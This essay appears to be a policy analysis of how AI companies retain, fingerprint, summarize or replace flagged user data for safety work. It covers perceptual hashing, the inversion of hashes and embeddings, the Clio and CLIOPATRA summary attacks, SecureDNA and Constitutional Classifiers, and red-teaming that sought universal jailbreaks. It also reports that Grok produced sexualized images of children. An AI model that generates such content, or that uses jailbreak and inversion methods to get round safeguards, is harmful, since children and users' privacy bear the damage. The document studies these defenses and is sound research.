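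Customers also have an incentive to undervalue the safety benefit of retention. If Anthropic fails to notice someone using its models to break into a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital rather than on a law firm with zero retention. A company that lets its customers choose the policy will therefore tend to store less than the public would want. The public also has an interest in privacy, but the hospital's patients have no say in the policy.

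### What deletion destroys

Deleting the text can hurt the person the rule is supposed to protect. For example, the recruiter believes that pasting résumés led to their ban. If OpenAI deleted the messages but kept the ban, the recruiter would have no messages to cite as evidence.

Deleting only part of a record can be worse for the user than keeping all of it. Under its general schedule, Anthropic can keep a classification score for five years after deleting the flagged chat, which leaves an accusation that nobody can check against the text. A company that deletes the text for the user's sake should also delete the score, or at least stop using it against the user. Willing advises businesses to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals, and consumers have just as much reason to ask.

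A company could give users a copy of the disputed conversation when it bans them, then delete its own. Innocent users could keep the proof, and the company would no longer have to guard it. But a user could edit the copy before an appeal, so the company would need a way to verify it. The company also couldn't return CSAM or detailed weapon instructions to the person who had asked for them.

Deletion can also protect wrongdoers, including the company. According to MLex, the judge in the *New York Times* case issued her order partly to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. People who use ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might well delete their chats more often than others, and so might people who use it to plan a crime.

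A company may prefer to have no record of what its model told someone who later hurt people. US courts can penalize a company that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but they have little basis for doing so if a routine schedule deleted the records before then. If OpenAI had deleted the Tumbler Ridge suspect's conversations 30 days after banning the account, nobody could have reviewed them after the shooting to judge whether the company should have called the police.

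## The case for keeping a fingerprint: hashes, embeddings and summaries

A company can keep a fingerprint computed from a conversation instead of storing the conversation or deleting it outright. After the originals are gone, the fingerprint might let the company recognize a file it has seen before, or notice that forty accounts have sent requests for the same thing. This works well for images that somebody has already identified. It works less well for text, because a fingerprint that captures what a message means often contains enough information for someone to recover the words.

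### From a file to a fingerprint

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, cuts a file into blocks of bits and mixes each block in turn into a running 256-bit value. The value after the last block is the file's hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company that has deleted a file but kept its hash can later confirm that a copy on a suspect's laptop is identical to the deleted file.

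Anyone who resizes a photo or saves it again gives it a new cryptographic hash. A perceptual hash is meant to survive such changes. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, works as follows:

1. Shrink the image and convert it to grayscale.
2. Blur it and reduce it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
3. Describe the grid as a sum of wave patterns, using a discrete cosine transform, and keep the 256 numbers that represent the broadest patterns of light and dark.
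4. Find the median of those numbers, then write 1 for each number above it and 0 for the rest.

The result is 256 bits that record the rough layout of the picture. Color and fine detail are gone.

To compare two images, a company counts the positions at which their hashes differ. Suppose the hash of a known image begins 1110 0111 0111 1011 and the hash of a new upload begins 1110 0101 0111 1010. These 16 bits differ in two places. If the other 240 differ in 12, the total is 14. PDQ's recommended limit is 31, so the images count as a match. Two unrelated images would typically differ in about 128 places, as two series of 256 coin tosses would. A company can raise the limit to catch more heavily edited copies, but it will get more false matches.

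PhotoDNA, an older system from Microsoft, applies the same idea with a longer hash of 1,152 bits. More than 70 companies use it, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar et al., 2024).

### Recognizing known images without holding them

NCMEC and similar organizations examine suspected CSAM, compute hashes of the images they confirm, and share the hashes with companies. A company hashes each upload and compares it with the shared list, so it doesn't need a reference collection of illegal images. It still holds any upload that matches, and after reporting one in the US, it must preserve the file for a year. US courts disagree about whether police may open such a file without a warrant.

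Victims can use the same technique. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report sexual images taken of them when they were under 18. The person's device computes a PDQ hash of the image, so the image itself never leaves the device, and participating platforms check uploads against the hash. The service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024).

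A hash list can't recognize an image that nobody has added to it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that 84% of the 15,079 reports the company sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 came from hash matches and 13% came from its classifier for unknown material. The 13% gives an idea of how much a company would miss by relying on lists alone.

The true share of new material is probably higher than 13%, because known images are much easier to find.

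Somebody also has to hold originals for the system to work. An analyst must look at an image before its hash goes on a list, and the developers of a classifier for new CSAM need some way to train it to recognize CSAM. Sharing hashes lets a few specialist organizations review images on behalf of thousands of companies.

### Auditing LAION-5B without looking at the images

An audit of LAION-5B best shows what investigators can do with fingerprints. LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than five billion links to images, with captions, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used parts of it to train their model. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory set out to measure how much CSAM the dataset contained. His team could not legally view such images to check them, according to a 404 Media report archived in the AI Incident Database.

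Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, classifiers and a nearest-neighbor search. The search finds images whose embeddings are close to that of an image already identified, so it can find material that isn't on any hash list. In one segment of the data, PhotoDNA matched 27 images, and searching from those produced 2,773 candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

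The researchers then needed someone who was allowed to view the suspected material, so they reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside checks validated 1,008. The researchers thought that number was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They had examined about 32 million entries, less than 1% of the dataset.

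In August 2024 LAION (2024), the organization behind the dataset, released a cleaned version. LAION had compared the dataset with lists from the Canadian centre, the Internet Watch Foundation and Stanford, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 validated ones, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Some of those lists contained hashes of the web addresses as well as of the images, so LAION could delete a bad link without anyone sending it a readable list of links to CSAM.

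More than 2,200 of the suspected entries in the 2023 audit remained unvalidated. An authorized person could check an image only if it was still online. If an AI company kept only the hash of a suspicious new upload, nobody could check the image later. The company would learn what it had deleted if the image later appeared on a list, but otherwise it could not tell from the hash what the image showed.

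### Why a paraphrase defeats a hash

The questions "How do I reset my router?" and "What's the way to restore my router's factory settings?" ask for the same thing, but their cryptographic hashes are unrelated. A perceptual hash works for images because a copy of a photo keeps the same broad pattern of light and dark. Text has no comparable pattern, because a user can replace every word without changing the meaning, or reverse the meaning by adding "not".

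Hashes of text can still identify a known malware sample, a leaked document, or a prompt that many accounts have pasted word for word. They could also make it safer to give a banned user the only copy of a disputed conversation. If the company keeps a cryptographic hash of the conversation, it can hash the copy that the user returns with an appeal and see whether anything has changed.

A plain hash would be unsafe for a short message, since someone could hash millions of likely sentences until one matched. The company could prevent this by adding a long random number to the conversation before hashing it, giving the user the number along with the copy, and deleting its own copy of the number. Nobody could then test a guess without the user's help, but the evidence would be lost if the user lost the file.

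To recognize texts with similar meanings, a company needs an embedding, a list of often about 700 to 1,600 numbers that a model produces from a text. The model has learned in training to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so the two router questions would get similar lists. Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor groups requests this way, although it also needs the text of the most suspicious ones.

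Requests with similar meanings can have different intents. A toxicologist and a poisoner might ask nearly the same question, and the embeddings of their questions would be nearly the same too. A label such as "biology, high risk" takes up less space and reveals less, but it leaves out the context. A written summary preserves more of the context, so a company might hope to keep summaries instead of conversations.

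### What Clio can find

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) is the best-documented system for summarizing conversations in bulk. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, what the user asked for, leaving out private details. The system computes an embedding of each description and groups similar ones. Another model then writes a title and summary for each group. For ordinary research, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, a final model removes summaries that still contain private information, and analysts see only what remains.

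Clio is accurate enough to be useful, and it is cheap. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has also found misuse that checking conversations one at a time would miss. For example, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them. By comparing Clio's groups with the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues also discovered that the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with résumés or were playing Dungeons & Dragons. The résumé result makes the banned recruiter's story about OpenAI a little more plausible.

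The safety version of Clio is much less private than the research version. It skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace a result back to individual accounts. When a group of conversations looks suspicious, a few reviewers may read flagged ones. Clio reduces how much people have to read, but Anthropic still needs the original conversations to decide whether a suspicion is correct.

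Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. This is a serious limitation for biological weapons, where one conversation could be the entire case. Summaries also contain only what someone thought to ask for beforehand. If investigators later learn that attackers have been using a particular technique, they can search stored text for it, but a one-line summary probably won't mention it.

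The summaries can also overstate harm. In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and exaggerate safety problems, partly because the model's instructions slightly favor groups that clearly describe harmful behavior. A model asked to find something wrong in every conversation will also find something, however minor. These errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). If a company deleted a chat but kept such a summary in the user's file, it could be preserving an exaggeration.

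Even a summary of many conversations can be an information hazard. Before sharing results with the outside researchers, Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Some of those groups had descriptions that explained how users had got around its safeguards.

### Can someone rebuild an image from its hash?

Take It Down has told its users that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues tested this by training a model to turn hashes back into pictures, using only 1,000 photos of celebrities' faces and a graphics card from 2015. The rebuilt pictures often showed the right hair color, hair length and face shape. The researchers concluded that companies should treat perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the images. They wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 but had received no reply by the time they published.

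Their measurements are less alarming than that conclusion. They hashed each rebuilt picture and calculated the percentage of bits that matched the original's hash. The table gives results for three systems, including NeuralHash, which Apple designed to detect CSAM. They used PDQ for the first two columns of results and aHash for the last. aHash is a simpler hash that records which parts of a picture are lighter than average.

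| Hash the researchers tried to reverse | Length | Average similarity by PDQ | Best case by PDQ | Average similarity by aHash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 61% | 73% | 87% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 55% | 70% | 66% |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 53% | 67% | 71% |

Unrelated pictures share about 50% of their PDQ bits by chance, so an average of 55% indicates a poor reconstruction. Two pictures usually count as a match if at most 31 of their PDQ bits differ, which is a similarity of about 88%. None of the rebuilt pictures would count as a copy of the original by that standard. The higher aHash scores suggest that the model recovered the general arrangement of light and dark but little else.

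Madden and colleagues got a more reassuring result the same year. Their reconstructions failed on a varied set of images. They had some success with PhotoDNA hashes of handwritten digits and celebrity faces, but the people were unrecognizable. They point out that portraits all have a similar layout, so a model can produce something face-like without learning much from the hash.

Today's image generators are far better than those either team used and would produce sharper pictures. But a PDQ hash is only 32 bytes long, so most of the detail in a convincing portrait would have to come from the generator, and the practical danger might be a realistic picture of the wrong person.

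A hash reveals more to someone who can already guess what was hashed. Anyone with a copy of a photo can hash it and check whether a user's record contains a match. Detection works the same way, so a better hash can't remove the risk. A company that keeps hashes of users' private images should restrict access to them and delete the ones it no longer needs, even if nobody can turn them back into pictures.

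### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings of text are much easier to reverse. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 25 words each) exactly. They then tested hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names, and recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the main experiment and got 94%, although the rate was far lower in another setting.

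More recently, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested newer commercial products on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short question. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was the easiest of the three models to reverse.

| Study | Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% |
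| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 61% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related requests | 47% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General requests | 25% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Short pieces of code | 10% |

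The lower figures from 2026 don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes searched much less thoroughly for the right words. In the 2023 study, a thorough search raised exact recovery from about 15% to 61% in one of the OpenAI tests. Elaasar and Lopes describe their results as specific to one attack, not as an upper limit on recovery. The health figure may also be unusually high because many of those requests follow a common pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...".

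Whether an embedding is a good choice for storage depends heavily on the length of the text. An embedding protects a long, hazardous answer fairly well, since an attacker might recover half to two-thirds of the words in a passage of about 100 words but lose their exact order and the quantities. Because short, embarrassing questions are poorly protected, embeddings are better at containing information hazards than at protecting users' privacy, which is the reverse of what a company might expect. The protection for long answers disappears if the company splits them into short pieces and embeds each one separately, as many search systems do.

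A company can make the original text harder to recover by adding a little random noise to each embedding. In one test by Morris and colleagues, noise reduced search quality by only about 2% but cut the score for reconstructed text to 13% of its original level. They call this a defense against naive attacks, and an attacker who expected the noise might do better. Methods of reversing embeddings also improve, so a stored collection that looks safe this year may be readable in five years.

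Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the original text, and this evidence supports that recommendation. A customer promised zero retention would have good reason to object if the provider deleted prompts but kept an embedding of each one.

### Extracting secrets from summaries

Clio's summaries seem safer because each one describes a group of people. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no groups with private data. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) examines an attacker who knows a few facts about someone, plants conversations in the system, and then reads the published summaries.

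Researchers built their own copy of Clio and added artificial medical conversations to real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. Among 1,000 conversations summarized by Claude models, the attack revealed the disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

The attack succeeded less often in larger collections. With 100,000 conversations, it extracted the disease in only 2% of cases, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms, but in those cases the answer was always correct. Anthropic's 2026 studies each used about 250,000 conversations, and a random sample of Claude's traffic would probably leave out most of what an attacker had planted.

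For the 2026 release, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries. They identified nobody, but they worked only from the published data. Anthropic also considered an attack using planted conversations and judged its difficulty "far out of proportion to the reward". Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn about a study in advance, and that operators of large networks of fake accounts could supply the conversations. Both sides can be right, because the attack is a poor way to learn a random stranger's diagnosis, but somebody might go to the trouble to learn a politician's.

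At the first stage, before the attack began, the Claude model that wrote the individual descriptions left the disease in 49% of them and the person's gender in 53%, despite instructions to exclude identifying details. A company that keeps one summary per conversation, linked to an account, would store this kind of information about a named user, without the protection of grouping it with other users' summaries.

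### Hiding the list itself

A list of fingerprints can also be dangerous to share, as companies that make synthetic DNA have found. They need to check orders against a list of hazardous sequences, but customers want to keep their orders secret, and biosecurity experts don't want to publish a list that could help someone choose a weapon. Ordinary hashes wouldn't hide the list, because public databases contain the genomes of most known pathogens, and anyone with the hashed list could hash those genomes and see which ones were on it.

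SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography to keep both the orders and the list secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes the design, which in outline has four steps:

1. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each piece with a random number.
2. It sends the disguised pieces to several key servers. Each server holds part of a secret key and applies that part without being able to read the piece.
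3. The software combines the replies and removes its random number. This leaves a hash that it could not have computed without the key servers.
4. It sends the hashes to a database of hazards hashed with the same key, and the database returns any matches.

The system hides the order from the key servers and the list from the DNA company. A thief who stole the database couldn't test guesses against it without going through the key servers. Laboratories with a legitimate need can get a token that exempts particular hazards, so a match does not automatically stop their work.

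Each answer still tells a customer something, and someone who submitted enough sequences could work out what was on the list, so the system has to limit queries and look for suspicious patterns of matches. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found a weakness in how the system's computers verified one another, which could in some circumstances have let an attacker evade the limits. The developers have since fixed it. Keeping the list secret depends on knowing who is asking and how often, as well as on the mathematics, which held up.

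AI companies could use a similar protocol to share lists of malware or stolen documents without revealing the entries to one another. Such a protocol would be much harder to use for dangerous prompts. SecureDNA relies on exact matches and detects altered sequences by including predicted variants in its database, but nobody could list all the ways to phrase a dangerous question.

For images, Hawkes and colleagues suggest a related technique, private set intersection, which would show a platform only the Take It Down hashes that match something it already hosts. They say researchers still need to develop a protocol suitable for a service with billions of images. Apple planned to use a version of the technique to scan photos being uploaded to iCloud, then abandoned the plan.

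A hidden list is also difficult to challenge. Critics of Apple's plan feared that a government could pressure Apple or NCMEC into adding images that had nothing to do with child abuse, such as a protest poster, and that users would have had no way to see the change. The same could happen with an AI company's secret list of forbidden documents. Someone outside the company would have to inspect the entries, which would require the originals, or at least access to an organization that still had them.

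## The case for training and testing on substitutes

Engineers can build misuse detectors using labeled examples that don't come from users. A company can have a model write the examples, build a detector from data that is lawful to hold, or send its engineers to an organization that is permitted to hold real hazardous content. If these methods work, the company no longer needs to stockpile flagged conversations to train detectors, and it can decide what to keep based only on what is needed for investigations, appeals and audits.

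### Generating examples from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are the best-tested detectors of this kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company makes them:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
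2. A model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes questions covering the whole list, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and imitating known attacks.
4. Engineers train the classifier on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text that teaches it what to leave alone.

The harmless text came from contractors, not from users' chats. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for anyone to attempt the misuse.

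Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it useless as a product. Later versions kept most of the protection and refused far fewer ordinary requests.

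| Classifier | Subject of the rules | Refusals on real traffic | Result under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 44% | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| 2025 improved version | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | Success rate of automated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| 2025 improved version | All four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% | Fewer successes than the prototype on a sample of recorded attacks |
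| 2026 successor | All four kinds of weapon | 0.05% | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreak |

The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the increase was not statistically significant. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that someone in the company's bug-bounty program found one universal jailbreak in the first generation of classifiers.

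*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A detector that uses very little compute reads the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Most of the drop from 0.38% must have come from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or a different subject, because the older design refused only 0.073% when the researchers reran it.

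Because the training data was still synthetic, Anthropic has shown that it can build a usable weapons classifier without an archive of real misuse, but not without dangerous text. The model that writes the training examples has no training to refuse, and some of its harmful answers may be as detailed as anything a user could extract. Synthetic data therefore solves the privacy problem much better than it solves the information hazard. One advantage over a store of users' conversations is that the company can delete the examples after training and generate more from the same rules when needed.

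### How a nuclear classifier crossed the classification barrier

Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem with nuclear weapons, because its staff were not allowed to know exactly what they were looking for. The people who did know worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. They couldn't share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't want to show them its users' conversations.

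NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment and used what they learned to compile a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic, along with some example prompts. Two Anthropic teams then turned the indicators into a classifier.

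To check the classifier, Anthropic generated test prompts, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through it. It sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts judged whether each score matched the correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. A company spokesperson said that, to protect privacy, Anthropic had generated them instead of using real conversations.

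The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The test was too small to support that. Anthropic didn't say how many of the prompts were benign, but the number can be estimated from the published percentages. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so 3.8% of all the prompts must equal 5.2% of the harmful ones, which makes about 73% of the prompts harmful. If there were 300 in total, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would have about a one in five chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. It is also unclear how independent the test was. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that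 Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it, whereas Anthropic mentions only testing.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, and it did produce false alarms. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together and so has more context. The company concluded that real conversations often fall into gray areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

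The classifier also flagged some deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know the company had switched it on. This is useful evidence that the classifier works outside the laboratory, but professional testers using such prompts are probably easier to catch than someone who is trying to hide. Anthropic published no error rate for live traffic and no count of real attempts.

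The arrangement kept both secrets, but it had drawbacks for each side. The NNSA presumably left its most sensitive indicators off the list, so the classifier can't look for them directly. And because the agency judged synthetic prompts and apparently no real ones, Anthropic had to decide for itself that the flagged conversations were harmless, which is the kind of judgment it had needed the agency's help with. Still, the arrangement seems worthwhile, because neither side could have built the classifier alone. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

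### Joining lawful parts

None of this is easy to apply to CSAM, because a company that asked a model to generate realistic abuse images as training data would be committing a crime. Developers can instead train one detector on adult pornography and another on ordinary pictures of children, then flag an image when it scores high on both. Each collection can be lawful, although privacy laws such as the GDPR restrict the use of children's photographs.

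Detecting these parts separately doesn't reliably identify abuse images. A photo of a family on a beach might set off both detectors, and a medical photograph of a child could score even higher. An abuse image with little nudity might set off neither. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), a Polish study, accepts that some concepts carry over from models trained on adult pornography, but concludes that this approach doesn't give a full picture.

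A classifier can also be trained on file paths, the names of a file and the folders that contain it, which are much easier to obtain legally than images. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes one such classifier. In its test, more than 90% of the files it flagged were CSAM, and it found more than 90% of the CSAM. But this works only if people give their files revealing names, and an image uploaded to a chatbot may arrive with a name like "IMG_2041" and no folders. The method is probably more useful to police searching a seized computer.

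Developers also judge whether an image generator could produce illegal images by checking whether it can produce their lawful components. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults should be presumed able to combine them. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, illustrates this with harmless stand-ins. The researchers trained models on pictures of blond people without glasses and of other people with glasses, but never on a picture of a blond person with glasses. After training on 750 pictures with glasses, a model produced the missing combination about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 such pictures, the rate was 1.5%.

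Some developers hope to prevent the combination by removing one part of it from the training data, but incomplete removal may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said her team had filtered out about 94% of the images of children and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

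These experiments are legal and anyone can repeat them, but they measure the wrong thing for a company that wants to know whether its product is safe. Many general-purpose image models can draw both children and adults, so most of them would be presumed unsafe, and that presumption doesn't show whether a company's filters would stop an actual request.

### Training where the images already are

A detector can be trained on real abuse images without the developer taking a copy, if the training happens at an organization allowed to hold them. The Polish researchers worked with material that experts at NASK-Dyżurnet, a public agency, had collected and labeled in their daily work. They designed a set of categories from the labels, then trained a neural network to recognize those categories.

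Kale and colleagues summarize who can do what, mainly from a US point of view:

| Group | Hold CSAM | Train a detector on it | Generate it to test a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC and the IWF | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Police forces have the most freedom to do this work, but they may lack the money and technical expertise. AI companies have both but are barred from most of the work. Hotlines can give a company limited, secure access for building detection tools, but they can't test generative models on the company's behalf.

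Working through a partner is also slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when a Thorn model performs badly, the team has to wait for partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM to explain what went wrong. If the engineers could look at the errors themselves, they might fix some of them the same afternoon.

Outsiders have trouble checking the result too. The Polish team reported that its classifier was about 90% accurate on the agency's data, but the only mistakes it could show readers were neutral images and adult pornography that the classifier had wrongly flagged. Readers can't examine the abuse images it missed to work out why. Kale and colleagues note that there is also no public benchmark, so a company choosing between two detectors can't easily tell which is better. A hotline could help by running every vendor's detector on the same sealed collection and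 publishing the scores. The hotline would need only the software, so the images could stay where they are.

### When the test could itself be a crime

A company can test a chatbot for dangerous biology by asking it questions and storing the answers securely. A similar test of an image generator may create CSAM, which US law generally forbids even when the purpose is to make the model safer. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test stand-in concepts or avoid such testing altogether. Rust-Smith said Thorn would do more such testing if the law were clearer.

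Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbor that would protect responsible testers from prosecution. She argues that people who misuse these models ignore the ban, so it mainly restrains the testers, who are working "with one hand tied behind their backs". She repeated the proposal in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of children at users' request and posted them on X.

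Her precedent comes from computer security, where the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith researchers under the main federal hacking law. The department could publish a similar letter about testing for CSAM, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be faster than passing a statute but much easier to undo, because a later administration could withdraw it. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with prosecutors, which might suit OpenAI, but most startups would be unable to get them.

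*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that an AI company's promise not to sue protects researchers from civil claims but not from criminal liability. States can't remove that liability on their own. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing CSAM, but a tester there could still face federal charges.

Offenders might pose as safety testers to claim the exemption, so Pfefferkorn would protect only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would make the exemption harder to abuse, but it would exclude independent researchers, who may be more willing to publish an embarrassing result.

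Another doubt is whether the companies that most need to test would do so. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but isn't convinced that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbor wouldn't require anyone to test, but it would stop a careless company from using legal risk, its best excuse, to justify not testing.

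Britain has chosen to approve testers in advance. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says existing law either blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce CSAM or exposes them to significant legal risk for doing so. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets a minister create defenses for people the government has authorized to test. The defenses can cover making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as offenses involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The minister can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it, withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions an offense punishable by a fine.

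The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until the minister writes regulations and both houses of Parliament approve them. The same act makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a tool designed to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offense was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, someone who downloads such a tool to study it will need a defense, such as showing that the purpose was to prevent or investigate crime.

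The British design gives the state more control over who runs these tests and what happens to the results. It also makes every tester wait for a government decision, and a model can go on sale in the meantime. Pfefferkorn's proposal would be faster for companies, but a prosecutor might be the first official to check whether a tester acted properly.

Neither country's approach settles what happens to the images. A test that gets a model to produce CSAM leaves the tester with illegal images that must be destroyed or guarded. The British regulations could set a deadline for deletion as a condition of authorization. In the US, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, says companies must report any illegal material that surfaces during testing to NCMEC or another relevant authority. A report to NCMEC would normally start the one-year preservation period, so a company that meant to avoid holding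 CSAM could end up holding a small amount.

For now, Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises companies to test lawful content, behavior and scenarios that resemble the illegal ones, with help from lawyers and child-safety specialists. It also advises them to decide beforehand what staff will do if a test produces something illegal. Tech Coalition has written a template for reporting such output to the CyberTipline. The template makes clear that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so analysts don't search for a child who may not exist.

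The Tech Coalition admits that these legal limits restrict what testing can reveal. It also warns against judging a company by its number of failures, since 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is very different from 500 in 10 million. The warning is fair, but it also suits the group's members. A company that wants credit for rigorous testing should publish both the number of failures and the number of attempts.

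Researchers may eventually be able to test image generators without making a picture. These models start from random noise and refine it in steps, and Kale and colleagues suggest auditing a model before it finishes. If that worked reliably, a company could learn what its model would produce and would have much less to report, store or destroy.

### Do invented examples resemble real misuse?

Kale and colleagues object that the prompts testers invent may not reflect how offenders behave, and that accurate classifiers need data from offenders. People who trade abuse material can develop slang and habits that an engineer would not guess. A detector trained on an engineer's guesses might score well on a test made from those guesses but fail in use.

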